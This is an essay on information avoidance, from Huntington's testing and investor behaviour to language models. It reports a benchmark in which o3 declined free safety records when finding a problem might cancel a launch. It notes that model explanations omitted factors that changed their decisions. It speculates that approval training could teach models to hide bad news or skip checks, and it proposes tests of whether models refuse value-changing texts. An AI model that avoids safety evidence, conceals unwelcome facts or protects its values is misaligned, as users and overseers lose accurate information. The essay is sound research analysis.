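Ethnography is less useful for showing why people avoid a subject. Climate change is frightening, and one person can do little about it, so people might avoid the subject out of fear or helplessness as well as guilt over oil money. To separate these motives, a researcher would need to compare Norwegians with similar people who don't profit from oil. Even then, observation alone couldn't show what people would do differently if they faced the facts.

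### Testing for Huntington's disease

People also avoid facts that create no moral obligation, such as the result of the genetic test for Huntington's disease. The disease usually appears in early middle age, has no cure, and causes death about 20 years after it begins. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) followed 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada who had not taken the test when they joined the study.

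Over about ten years, only 7 percent took the test, and 5 percent took it before showing any signs of the disease. Excluding people who had already been tested might have made the rate unusually low, but it is similar to rates found elsewhere.

The laboratory charges $200 to $300 for the test, and the required consultations can double the cost. Many people pay for it themselves even though insurance would cover it, probably to keep the result private. So some of those who stayed untested may have worried about who else would find out. But the cost is small compared with what is at stake in deciding when to retire or whether to have children, so price alone is a poor explanation for why so few took the test.

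People were most likely to take the test for Huntington's disease when a doctor could already see clear signs of it. If they wanted information only to make better decisions, we might expect more of them to take the test while they were still unsure. Many of those who didn't take it were far too optimistic. Among untested people whose examining doctor was at least 99 percent confident that their signs showed the disease, the average estimate of the chance of carrying the gene was 52 percent, and 11 percent said there was no chance at all. The disease can impair thinking, which might explain this optimism, but Oster and colleagues found the same optimism in people with only mild signs.

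Untested people also lived as if they were healthy. People who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire in a given period as people who knew they didn't. Untested people retired at the same rate as known non-carriers, and only the untested people with the strongest signs showed any hint of retiring earlier. Some untested people may therefore have spent their last healthy years at work when they would rather have stopped.

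Oster and colleagues don't consider this a mistake. They explain it with Brunnermeier and Parker's model, in which people can be better off with false hope even though it leads to some bad decisions.

A test result could still have moral consequences, because carriers can pass the disease on to their children. Some people might skip the test to avoid facing the question of whether to have children. The study gives little support to that idea, since people who knew they were carriers were more likely to report a pregnancy than people who knew they weren't. But few pregnancies occurred, and people who take the test may differ from those who avoid it.

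### Investors who look away

An investor who checks her account learns only about her own money. In *The ostrich effect*, Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) compared daily stock prices with how often people looked at their accounts in Sweden's state pension system and at Vanguard, a large American investment company. For each percentage point higher the market stood relative to its average over the previous four days, Swedes looked 120 to 140 more times a day in total, just over 1 percent of the usual number. Vanguard's customers logged in 18,000 to 23,000 more times, about 4 to 6 percent of the average.

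People also log in to trade, and they may trade more when prices rise. Karlsson and colleagues adjusted for the number of trades in the Swedish data, and the pattern remained. For Vanguard, they could adjust only for the trading volume of the whole market, which is cruder. News coverage might also increase when the market is rising, although they knew of no evidence that it does.

Daily totals of account checks can't show whether investors are avoiding bad news or enjoying good news. An investor who checks once a week out of habit, and a few extra times after a rise, produces the same pattern as one who stops looking after a fall.

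A later study, *Financial Attention* by Sicherman, Loewenstein, Seppi and colleagues (2016), followed individual accounts in 2007 and 2008. Investors logged in much more often than they traded, and they looked less after the market fell over a day, a week or a month. Not everyone did this, and an early abstract by Loewenstein, Seppi and colleagues, *The Ostrich Effect*, divides investors into "ostriches" and "anti-ostriches". According to Carnegie Mellon University, the tendency is stable in individual investors, so a string of busy days is unlikely to explain it.

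Looking away might also help investors. Columbia Business School reports that the ostriches were less likely to trade after a fall, and suggests that this may have kept them from overreacting. An investor who knows she tends to panic has a reason not to check her account, much as the smoker in Carrillo and Mariotti's model has a reason not to read the report. But someone who just can't bear to look would also trade less, so the records don't show whether the benefit was intended.

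Neither the investors nor most of the people at risk of Huntington's needed an excuse for treating anyone badly. Avoiding information therefore does not by itself show a moral motive, even when it has moral consequences.

### Where the field and the laboratory agree

In both settings, avoidance depended strongly on how easy it was. More Chicago households avoided the collector when they could do so by ticking a box, and Alaskan shoppers stopped making detours when the weather made walking unpleasant. In the laboratory, small payments and a change of default had similar effects.

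In the experiment across 20 countries, the chance to stay ignorant reduced fair choices by about a third, and the box on the flyer reduced the number of givers by a similar proportion. This may be a coincidence, since the box let people avoid a request rather than a fact.

The laboratory and field results differ for people who don't avoid. Dictators who choose to look are on average more generous than those who have no choice. If the same pattern held in the field, people who opened the door when the flyer had the box should have been more willing to give than people who had no warning. DellaVigna and colleagues found that they were slightly less willing, although the difference could be due to chance.

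Field studies can follow people for years and show how avoidance harms them, as when someone with Huntington's puts off retiring. Their main weakness is that they rarely record what people expected to learn. The login records don't show whether an investor expected a loss or was on holiday, and nobody asked the Boston shoppers what they expected to do if a collector spoke to them. Oster and colleagues did ask people how likely they thought they were to carry the gene, but many answers were so far from the medical evidence that they may reflect the result people hoped for rather than the one they feared.

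## Tests of information avoidance in language models

Field researchers rarely know what people who avoided information expected to learn. Researchers testing a language model can state that expectation in the prompt, change one detail, and rerun the scenario with no memory of the earlier run. The preprint *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) uses these advantages in SAFE, a large benchmark of scenarios in which a model can look for safety problems before it acts.

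### Inspecting before a launch

In each scenario, the model plays a professional who is about to launch an AI system, such as a clinical director with an emergency triage assistant. A successful launch earns 100 points, a launch that later fails loses 150, and a delayed or cancelled launch earns nothing. The model can first inspect evidence about the system's safety or launch without inspecting it. If it inspects, it receives a finding and decides whether to halt, launch, or launch with a partial fix.

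The scenarios cover healthcare, financial fraud, content moderation, cybersecurity and drug discovery. Tafveez varied four things within each field:

- The stated chance of finding a problem was 10, 40 or 70 percent.
- The likely problem ranged from a mislabelled setting that affects nobody to a systematic bias against a protected group, with two levels of severity in between.
- Inspecting cost 0, 10, 30 or 60 points. In a fifth, "extreme" condition, it instead triggered a mandatory review that might cancel the project.
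- The evidence was a named report, a report that might exist somewhere in the records, or a mass of background material.

Together these make 900 scenarios. Tafveez ran each one five times on four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a named report was available, the models inspected it in these percentages of runs:

| | All scenarios | Negligible severity | High severity | 10% chance of a problem | 70% chance of a problem |
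|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 85% | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 39% | near 100% | 60% | 74% |
| o3 | 48.3% | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% |

The severity of the possible problem affected inspection rates the most. Models also inspected less often when inspecting used up more points, though this hardly changed Opus's rate. The chance of a problem mattered much less, and o3 inspected slightly less often at 70 percent than at 40. Moving a scenario from one profession to another changed a model's inspection rate by 10 to 16 percentage points, about as much as making a problem seven times more likely.

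### What the points justify

A model that skips an inspection isn't necessarily avoiding information, because the inspection may use more resources than the information is worth. Good's theorem applies only to free information.

Let *p* be the chance of a problem, and assume that a problem makes the launch certain to fail unless the model halts it. The expected scores are:

Launching without looking: 100(1 − *p*) − 150*p* = 100 − 250*p*

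Looking, and halting if there is a problem: 100(1 − *p*) = 100 − 100*p*

The inspection is therefore worth the difference, 150*p*, before its cost.

| Chance of a problem | Value of inspecting | Costs at which skipping scores better |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 points | 30 and 60 |
| 40% | 60 points | none, though a cost of 60 makes the two equal |
| 70% | 105 points | none |

When inspecting costs 60 points, skipping is the better choice if *p* is below 0.4. Across the four costs in points, a model that only maximized its score would inspect half the time when *p* was 0.1 and every time when *p* was 0.7, a rise of 50 percentage points. Three of the models showed rises of only 13 to 21 percentage points, and Opus already inspected almost every time when *p* was 0.1.

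This comparison is a little unfair to the models. Tafveez told them how likely a problem was and how bad such problems tend to be, but not how likely a problem was to make the launch fail. Some problems, such as a mislabelled setting, presumably wouldn't. If a problem has probability *q* of causing failure, launching with a known problem is worth 100 − 250*q*, so halting is better only if *q* is above 0.4. Below that, the model would launch whatever it found, so the inspection is worth nothing.

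If only medium and high severity problems cause failure, the chance of a problem should affect only half of the scenarios, and the expected rise falls to 25 points. It falls to about 20 if the averages also include the extreme condition, in which most of the models nearly always inspected. Sonnet's rise of 21 points matches this calculation.

But Sonnet responded to probability mainly outside the high-severity scenarios, where it should matter most. It inspected in 98 percent of high-severity runs, so the chance of a problem can have made almost no difference there. A model that considered only points would have skipped at least 13 percent of those inspections, because the chance of a problem was 10 percent and inspecting took 30 or 60 points. Sonnet and GPT-5.5 seem to have inspected for serious problems almost regardless of the odds. They may have given weight to the people a biased system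 would harm, whom the points leave out, or they may just have been cautious.

Many of the skips are easy to justify by the points at stake. When the likely problem is a mislabelled setting, spending any points to find it is a waste, and o3 skipped 85 percent of those inspections. Opus inspected in 85 percent of those cases, so it often spent points on a report with no practical use. At high severity, o3 skipped in 11 percent of runs, which is no more than the points would justify, although the average doesn't show whether it skipped the right ones. A skip is hard to justify when the problem is serious and the inspection uses no points, or when the chance of a serious problem is 70 percent.

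### A price, a duty and a threat

People in the hidden-payoff game may avoid looking because of what they would then feel obliged to do. To test for something similar, Tafveez took 50 of the scenarios and varied the consequences of reviewing the records separately from the number of points deducted for it, which was either 0 or 60. In one version, the model could use what it found however it liked. In another, it had to fix any problem before launch. A further version added that fixing the problem might delay or cancel the project.

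When looking was free and created no duty, all four models looked every time. Exley and Kessler found that people are less consistent, even when looking can only earn them more money. SAFE does require a yes or no answer, and people also look more often when they have to answer, but some still decline.

When looking meant losing 60 points, the rate of looking fell to 72 percent for Opus, 33 percent for GPT-5.5, 32 percent for Sonnet and 18 percent for o3. Much of this drop could come from calculating whether looking was worth the points. If the three probabilities were equally common in the 50 scenarios and every problem meant failure, a model deciding by points alone would look in one third to two thirds of the scenarios, depending on how it broke ties. The less serious scenarios would justify looking even less often.

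The duty to fix problems had little effect when looking carried no penalty. It lowered o3's rate of looking from 100 to 86 percent and Sonnet's to 96. Adding the possibility of delay or cancellation lowered Sonnet's rate to 90 percent and o3's to 40, while GPT-5.5 and Opus still looked every time. Tafveez concludes that the models were mostly responding to the threat to their score rather than to the duty to fix what they found.

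That distinction is less clear than it sounds. A dictator in the hidden-payoff game avoids the duty to be fair because fairness costs her a dollar, and she would have little reason to avoid a duty that cost her nothing. In SAFE, the duty had no stated downside until Tafveez mentioned cancellation. With that downside stated, o3 turned down free information in 60 percent of runs, apparently because of what it would have to do if it found a problem. This is strategic information avoidance in Golman and colleagues' sense.

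However, o3's refusals to look are not evidence of guilt or concern for self-image. A dictator who looks can still take the $6, whereas in SAFE the model must act on what it finds. Good's theorem assumes that the decision-maker can use the information as she likes, so it doesn't apply here. If a problem would not make the launch fail, looking can only lose points, even when looking itself carries no penalty, because it either changes nothing or leads to a cancelled launch. A system with no moral concerns would then refuse to look. If a problem would make the launch fail, the duty to act doesn't lower the model's score, because it should halt anyway. Refusing to look can then lower the model's own score and would also harm users. The 50 scenarios included low, medium and high severity, and the overall rate doesn't show how o3's refusals were divided among them.

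In other conditions, a duty made models inspect more often. At a price of 60 points, GPT-5.5's inspection rate rose from 33 percent with no duty to 47 percent with the duty alone and 55 percent with the duty and the threat of cancellation. The corresponding rates for Opus were 72, 92 and 96 percent. In the main benchmark's extreme condition, where just asking for the report could get the project cancelled, GPT-5.5, Opus and Sonnet inspected nearly every time. Tafveez suggests that mentioning requirements and reviews makes an inspection look like part of the procedure. Whatever the reason, a model that wanted to avoid burdensome knowledge should have inspected less.

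Tafveez also took individual cases in which a model had skipped inspection and changed one feature of the scenario to see whether the model would then inspect. Removing the cost reversed 91 to 100 percent of the selected skips, and raising the severity reversed 79 to 100 percent. Raising the chance of a problem to 70 percent reversed 66 percent for Opus but only 30 percent for Sonnet, 19 percent for GPT-5.5 and 9 percent for o3.

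Removing the duty reversed 64 percent of o3's selected skips, 8 percent of Sonnet's and none of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 had always looked when looking lost it no points, so its 23 skips must have come from scenarios in which looking lost it 60 points, and the edit left that deduction in place. The o3 result is further evidence that the model sometimes skipped because of what knowing would require it to do. But Tafveez chose cases in which the edit might matter, so the 64 percent doesn't measure how often o3 skips for this reason.

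### The reasons the models gave

After each decision, the model wrote a few sentences explaining it, and another language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, sorted the explanations into categories. Gemini classed 99 to 100 percent of the reasons for skipping as weighing costs against benefits, and none as strategic ignorance.

Gemini labeled none of the skips as strategic ignorance, and the order of the sorting rules doesn't explain this, because Gemini checked for that category first. It had to apply the label whenever a model treated not knowing as useful because learning would bring obligations, constraints or delays. Two people independently coded 90 inspection decisions and agreed with Gemini at least 92 percent of the time. But Tafveez drew those 90 using Gemini's own labels, so the sample was poorly suited to finding rare cases that Gemini had missed. The zero also applies only to the main benchmark,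 not to the separate experiment in which o3 turned down free records.

The models' explanations are a weak guide to what caused their decisions. Every prompt was full of points and percentages, which encourages answers that weigh gains against losses, and the models had to give their decision before their reasons. They also often left out things that had changed their decisions. When Tafveez replaced the vague background material with a report that might exist, 48 to 80 percent of the selected decisions to skip became decisions to inspect, although the new wording gave no more information about the risk. Only 20 to 68 percent of the new explanations mentioned the change. Sonnet, by contrast, mentioned a raised chance of a problem at least 92 percent of the time but changed its decision in only 30 percent of cases.

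So the lack of confessions is weak evidence. The experiment on price and duty is stronger, because it compares what the models did when the consequences of knowing changed.

### What SAFE leaves out

SAFE gave findings only to models that chose to inspect, so it has no equivalent of the dictators who were told the payoffs without being given a choice. It therefore can't show whether the option to skip inspection leads to more unsafe launches. When o3 inspected and found a problem that called for halting, it responded correctly 88 percent of the time, and both Claude models always did. We might infer that o3 would usually have halted in the scenarios it skipped, but the problems in those scenarios were less serious on average.

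Researchers could easily add the missing comparison by giving a model the finding in the same scenarios where it had chosen to skip it. A model starts each run with no memory of the last, whereas a person who plays a game both with and without the hidden fact may be affected by the first round. The comparison would remove the selection problem that makes so many of the human results hard to interpret.

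The points are also fictional. A model gains nothing from a successful launch in SAFE, and no patient suffers from a bad one, whereas the dictators in the laboratory divided real money. A model may behave differently if the scenario looks like a test. The evidence comes from one preprint about four models, and both companies have since released newer models, so the rates may not describe the systems people now use.

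Tafveez also told the models, in the prompt, that there was something they could inspect. In ordinary work, a model may have to notice useful information for itself. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) reports tests in which researchers put the solution to a task in a place where an agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, could come across it. Many agents found the solution and didn't use it. On SWE-Bench, a set of tasks in fixing faults in real software, over 96 percent of these agents never mentioned the solution in their reasoning. The researchers considered whether the agents suspected a trap, and found that very few did.

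A model that never registers a fact is inattentive rather than avoidant, since it can't decline what it hasn't noticed. In practice, overlooking a safety report does as much damage as avoiding it, but the remedies differ. Making the report more prominent should help an inattentive model but might have no effect on one that is trying to stay ignorant.

### A player without a self-image

SAFE borrows the idea of willful ignorance but changes the hidden-payoff game. In *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, Hua (2026) plans to have a language model play the original game. Hua starts from the theory that people stay ignorant to protect their self-image, and argues that a language model has no identity, emotions or moral self-image. If the theory is right, the model should therefore have no need for moral wiggle room.

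The model will play under three main conditions. In the first, it sees all the payoffs. In the second, the other party's payoffs are hidden, but the model can reveal them for free. In the third, the control, the model receives both payments and nobody else is affected. Hua predicts that the model will avoid information no more often in the hidden-payoff game than in the control, and that its choices won't depend on whether the payoffs were hidden.

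Six different instructions will tell the model how to choose between the options:

- follow the task literally;
- maximise the decision-maker's money;
- follow widely accepted norms of fairness, even at a cost;
- bear in mind that it may be unclear which norms apply;
- expect outside observers to judge and record the decision;
- take account of how people in a separate study judged such decisions.

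None of the instructions mentions whether to look at the payoffs. Hua will count the result as moral wiggle room only if the model reveals the payoffs less often than in the control and also chooses selfishly more often when they are hidden than when it sees them. A difference must be at least 10 percentage points to count as meaningful. Each combination of instruction and condition gets 40 runs, and another 40 if a difference reaches that threshold or the pattern is still unclear.

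Requiring both results is sensible because looking has a practical use only in the control, where the player receives both payments and earns more on average by looking. A model that only maximizes the decision-maker's payment would therefore look in the control but might not in the main game, where the first option always pays the decision-maker more. It would then pass the first part of the test even though it was not using ignorance as an excuse, but it would fail the second because it would make the selfish choice just as often when the payoffs were visible.

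A model could still pass both parts if it looked reliably when looking increased its payment, but in the main game sometimes failed to look and took the larger payment by default. It would then reveal the payoffs less often and act more selfishly when they were hidden. Exley and Kessler's main control, in which the payments go to two strangers, avoids much of this difficulty.

Forty runs are also too few for a 10-point threshold, unless the model does nearly the same thing every time. If it looks about half the time, the margin of error on a difference between two conditions is about plus or minus 22 points with 40 runs, and still about 15 with 80. If a model's true gap were 15 points, the same as for Exley and Kessler's participants, the measured difference would be less than 10 points about three times in ten with 40 runs. According to an earlier version of the plan, Hua intends to describe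 the model's behaviour rather than run formal statistical tests.

It is also hard to see which result would count against the theory. If wiggle room appears under some instructions, Hua will attribute it to those instructions rather than to anything like a self-image. That may be right. Krupka and Weber's ratings showed that people judge selfishness less harshly when the dictator didn't look, so a model that takes account of such judgements has a reason not to look. But a model might also reproduce human avoidance because it has learned the pattern from text, with no self-image involved. If wiggle room doesn't appear, the model may simply be attentive and fair, which would fit the self-image theory without showing that a self-image produces the behaviour in people.

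In a separate part of the study, people will rate selfish and fair choices made with and without the information. The February 2026 plan contains two opposite predictions for this part. In the description of the design, Hua expects people to assign less blame to a decision made in ignorance, but the formal hypothesis is that they will assign more. Neither result could therefore confirm a clear prediction made in advance.

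In March, Hua added an experiment in which people play the game themselves, with the usual payoffs, a more expensive fair option, or greater harm to the other person. The public registry entry, last updated in April 2026, lists the whole study as in development, with an end date of 31 December and no results.

### How much depends on the prompt

Studies of ordinary dictator games suggest that Hua's instructions could matter more than whether the payoffs are hidden. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, divide 100 units of money with a stranger. On average, it gave away 46.4 percent under a neutral prompt, 49.1 percent when the prompt described it as generous, and 22.1 percent when "selfish" replaced "generous".

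Even wording with no moral content can affect how much a model gives. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight models with ten neutral versions of the same request to divide money. Most models tended to split it equally, whereas people give away about 28 percent on average. But Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it used the word "Bitcoin". Several models also gave more when they received the long background instructions that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses for its chatbot.

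Telling a model to behave like a particular sort of person doesn't help much either. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma (2024) assigned models human identities and found that this didn't reliably produce human-like giving. The results varied with the model and the wording, in no clear pattern.

A 10-point difference found with one wording of the hidden-payoff game would therefore be weak evidence about a model's general tendencies. Running the same prompt more often would only measure the response to that prompt more precisely. Hua would need several neutral versions of each instruction, as Einwiller and colleagues used, and the difference would have to appear in most of them. SAFE would also need several wordings. Tafveez used a fixed template so that stray changes in wording couldn't be mistaken for effects of the experiment, but this leaves open whether o3 would still refuse free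 records if the threat of cancellation were worded differently.

### Information that would change a model's values

Neither study tests whether a model would avoid information to keep its values as they are. If a model reads in a safety report that a triage assistant puts patients at risk and then halts the launch, the simplest explanation is that the report triggered the model's existing concern for patients. Learning the hidden payoffs in Hua's game is as unlikely to give a new value to a model as to a human dictator.

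A test would need information that changes the model's later choices. Researchers could give a text to a random half of runs and check whether it altered choices on unrelated matters. They could then accurately describe the text and its effect to fresh copies of the model and offer it to them, with no penalty for reading it. For comparison, they would offer an equally long and unpleasant text without that effect. If the copies declined the first text more often, they might be protecting their present values.

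In another version, the model would commit to its later choices before deciding whether to read the text. If it had refused only to protect those choices, it should now agree to read, as with the dictator who could lock in her option before pressing the button. If it still refused, it might be following its training, because developers often train models to resist manipulation, and a text described as likely to change the model's values would look like manipulation.

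A model may also have little to protect within a single conversation, because any changes the text causes will usually disappear when the conversation ends. A more demanding experiment would let a model choose which of several texts its developers used to train it further, since changes from training would last.

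## Could a model learn avoidance from human behaviour?

If a model turned down a text that would change its values, it might be protecting those values, or it might have picked up a habit from people. What a model learns from people depends on how developers train it. A model trained to imitate people would copy the avoidance itself. A model trained to infer what people want from what they do would adopt whatever values it attributed to people who avoid information. A model trained to give answers that people approve of would learn what they reward, which may include not telling them things.

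### Copying people's choices

All language models begin by learning to imitate text that people have written. Centaur also learned directly from choices people made in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, made it by training Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on a dataset called Psych-101. The dataset contains 160 experiments written out as text, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Each transcript gives the instructions, then what one participant saw and chose. The researchers trained the model to predict only the participants' choices, not the experimenters' instructions.

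Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on participants whose data they had left out of its training. Judging by their scores, Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 percent to the response the person made, compared with 56 percent for the original Llama and 57 percent for specialised psychological models. Centaur also predicted choices better than Llama in experiments with an unfamiliar story, an extra option or a new subject area.

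Psych-101 doesn't seem to include any tests of information avoidance. The preprint *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) lists 40 kinds of task in a table, such as memory tests, gambles and slot-machine games, but none of them as information avoidance. The table groups similar studies, so it doesn't describe every experiment. But Binz and colleagues say the dataset is mostly about learning and decision-making, and that they plan to add social psychology and economic games. Helmholtz Munich mentions moral dilemmas in its announcement of the dataset, whereas the paper describes moral decisions and economic games as tests on material outside the training data.

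In some of these tasks, people have good reason to seek information. In the horizon task, for example, they choose between two slot machines after four practice plays. They try the less promising machine more often when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they will have time to use what they learn. A model trained on such choices should learn to seek information when it is useful. If Centaur did avoid information, that tendency would more likely come from Llama's original training text than from Psych-101.

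If researchers added thousands of transcripts of the hidden-payoff game to a model's training data, the model could learn that about 40 percent of people don't look, that nearly all of them take the larger payment, and that most people who look and find a conflict choose fairly. It could reproduce these percentages without anything like guilt or a self-image. It would also copy the choices people made out of laziness or confusion, which account for much of the ignorance in these games.

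Changing the default would show whether a model had learned more than how often people avoid information. In Grossman's experiment, ignorance almost disappeared when people had to click to avoid seeing the payoffs. If the transcripts left out that version, a model that had learned only the usual rate would still avoid the information about 40 percent of the time, but it should predict the drop if it had learned what makes people avoid information.

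### Predicting people and acting like them

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person throughout a whole task. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one slot machine pays more often for 50 rounds, then the other does. A model that predicts that the person will repeat their last choice will be right on most rounds. If the model plays the game itself, it will stay with the first machine long after the other one starts paying more often.

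When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play, it often adapted weakly to the change, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama adapted better, although it was worse at prediction. Centaur also made more errors than people on a card-sorting test that was not in its training data.

On the horizon task, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned about as much as people did (54.1 points compared with 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't change its behaviour as people do when they have more choices left. Both findings could be right even though they seem to conflict, because a model can match people's average behaviour without responding to the same things. A model could likewise avoid information as often as people do, but in different situations.

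Most dictators play only once, so a model doesn't have to predict a long sequence of choices, but it also has no earlier choices to learn from. In two experiments reported in the preprint, Centaur predicted no better than specialised models when it had to predict each response separately. Much of its advantage in those experiments came from seeing the same person's earlier responses.

Other critics question what Centaur has learned. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) suggests that hidden regularities in the training data may contribute to its success. Wei Liu and Nai Ding, in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that it has a fundamental limitation in understanding instructions. That would matter a great deal in the hidden-payoff game, where one sentence of instructions can determine whether people must click to look or click to stay ignorant. The University of Bristol's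 *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports tests in which Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Psych-101 may still be useful for studying avoidance if researchers add the right experiments, but Centaur's present results don't show that a model has learned avoidance.

### Working out what people want

A model that copies people's choices will also copy their mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to avoid this by inferring what people want from what they do, so that a machine can help them get it. Many versions assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. Such a method might infer that a man who smokes every day wants to smoke, even if he has been trying to quit for years.

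Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allow for systematic mistakes. In their example, Alice and Beth both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop, but find doughnuts hard to resist once they are close. Alice sets out for the café by the shortest route, passes the doughnut shop and goes in. Beth foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. Her detour is like refusing information to prevent a later choice that she doesn't want to make now.

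The algorithm models many possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, impatience, whether they foresee that impatience, and how randomly they act. It calculates how likely each would be to take the observed route, then uses Bayes' rule to find which explanations are most probable.

In one test, an agent went to the doughnut shop twice and took the detour to the café once. The algorithm inferred a 59 percent chance that the agent preferred the café, because avoiding temptation explained the detour well. A version that didn't allow for changing preferences inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and treated the detour as random. When Evans and colleagues showed the three journeys to 50 people, 54 percent thought the agent preferred the café, which is too close to half to give the algorithm much support.

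The algorithm can infer only the explanations that its designers include. In this model, a person's utility depends on where she is and what she does, not on what she knows, so the model cannot represent a dictator who feels guilty only if she knows she is causing harm. If she left the button alone, the algorithm would have to attribute her choice to something else, such as indifference, a false belief or a random slip. The designers could add guilt as an explanation, but they would have to decide how likely it is relative to the others.

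### Why more observations don't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot settle this. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π, and looks for a pair that produces it:

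*p*(*R*) = π

For any behaviour π and any set of wants *R*, some planner produces π from *R*, because a planner can be chosen that produces π whatever *R* is. So even an observer who knew what a dictator would do in every possible situation could attribute any wants to her, as long as he also attributed the right mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with this kind of problem, doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the dictator wants nothing and just behaves as she does. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, so she never makes a mistake. A computer program could build either from a description of her behaviour with very little extra code.

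Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't help distinguish a set of wants from its opposite. Suppose a dictator gives up $1 so that a stranger gets $4 more. She may care about him and choose well, or she may want both of them to have as little as possible and always choose the worst option by that standard. The second explanation reverses both her wants and her planner, so it is almost as simple as the first.

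The result depends on a reasonable measure of simplicity, since one could invent a programming language in which the right answer is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that a sensible account of human wants and biases would be more complicated than the absurd ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that we can never know what people want. People often agree about each other's aims and mistakes, which suggests that they share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". The experiments on information avoidance rely on them too. When Exley and Kessler's participants passed up money for themselves by not pressing a free button, it seemed natural to call this a mistake because we assume people want more money.

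### Three readings of the same refusal

Suppose an observer watches 100 people play the usual hidden-payoff game, and 40 of them take A without looking at the recipient's payoff. The observer could explain such a choice in three ways. The person may not care about the recipient. She may give the recipient's money a weight of 0.5 but not have looked because she was distracted. Or she may give it no weight, but would feel guilt as bad as losing $2 if she knowingly took A when it harmed the recipient.

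An assistant that knows the recipient's payoffs now has to decide whether to tell her. If it wants only to satisfy her preferences, as the observer understands them, its decision depends entirely on his explanation:

| Explanation | Value to her of being told | What the assistant does | Recipient's average if she isn't told | Recipient's average if she is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't care | 0 | Leaves it out to save her time | $3 | $3 |
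| She is fair-minded but distracted | +$0.50 | Tells her | $3 | $5 |
| She is avoiding guilt | −$0.50 | Hides it | $3 | $5 |

If the assistant isn't sure, it should tell her when a mistake is more likely than guilt, because the possible gain and loss are equal in this example. Exley and Kessler's results support telling her, since inertia explained more of the ignorance than excuses did. But some people who stayed ignorant through inertia would have been selfish anyway, so the information has no value for them.

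Asking her what she wants wouldn't be neutral either, because people stay ignorant less often when they have to say whether they want to know. If she is avoiding guilt, the question may take away the excuse that made ignorance comfortable. Her answer would also be more behaviour to interpret, and the assistant would need to assume that she was answering honestly and knew what she wanted.

The assistant may also have the wrong goal. If it hides the payoffs from the woman who is avoiding guilt, then on average she keeps 50 cents she would otherwise have given up to be fair, and the recipient loses $2. The assistant could understand her preferences correctly and still be wrong to help her satisfy them at the recipient's expense.

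### Training on approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate answers and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind they prefer. If people dislike answers containing information that gives them unwelcome duties, the model could learn to leave that information out. This is a conjecture, because it assumes that people's reluctance to seek such information also affects how they rate answers.

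Suppose the shopper from earlier asks an assistant to help her choose a coat. One answer describes the cut and the price, and another adds that the factory mistreats its workers. If she and people like her prefer the first answer, training on their preferences will reward the model for leaving out the mistreatment. At that stage the model is withholding information from the user, but isn't avoiding it itself.

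A model could learn to avoid information if it had to look up a factory's record before answering. Suppose people give an answer 10 points if it contains no bad news, 6 if it reports bad news, and 0 if they discover that the model found bad news and hid it. If half of factories have bad records, a model that checks and reports honestly averages 8 points, while one that never checks gets 10. Training that penalized both bad news and concealment would therefore reward the model more for not looking.

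A small reward for thoroughness could prevent this. If people gave 2 extra points to any answer that showed the model had checked, looking would average 10, the same as not looking, and a larger bonus would make looking score higher. The risk seems greater when developers train on feedback from the people who asked the questions. The shopper has more reason to resent the warning than a paid rater, who isn't buying the coat, so has no duty to avoid and may appreciate the warning.

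Approval training may have a related effect. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to predict what people had done in 94 standard dictator games. It predicted that people would give away 42.4 percent of the money on average, but they gave 30.6 percent. Capraro and colleagues speculate that training on human feedback may have contributed to this optimism about people.

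Their study didn't compare GPT-4 before and after that training, so the optimism could have come from the text the model learned from. Overestimating people's generosity is also very different from withholding unwelcome facts. A direct test would offer the same model free information that might create a duty for the user, both before and after approval training. Researchers could then see whether the model looked at the information less often after the training, and whether the change was greater when the raters themselves would have the duty.

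### A habit and a reason

*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that in every experiment it analyses, Centaur is continuing a story about another agent. If the story were about a dictator who didn't press the button, Centaur might correctly predict what she would do next. Her guilt would help explain the story, but it wouldn't give Centaur a reason to avoid the information.

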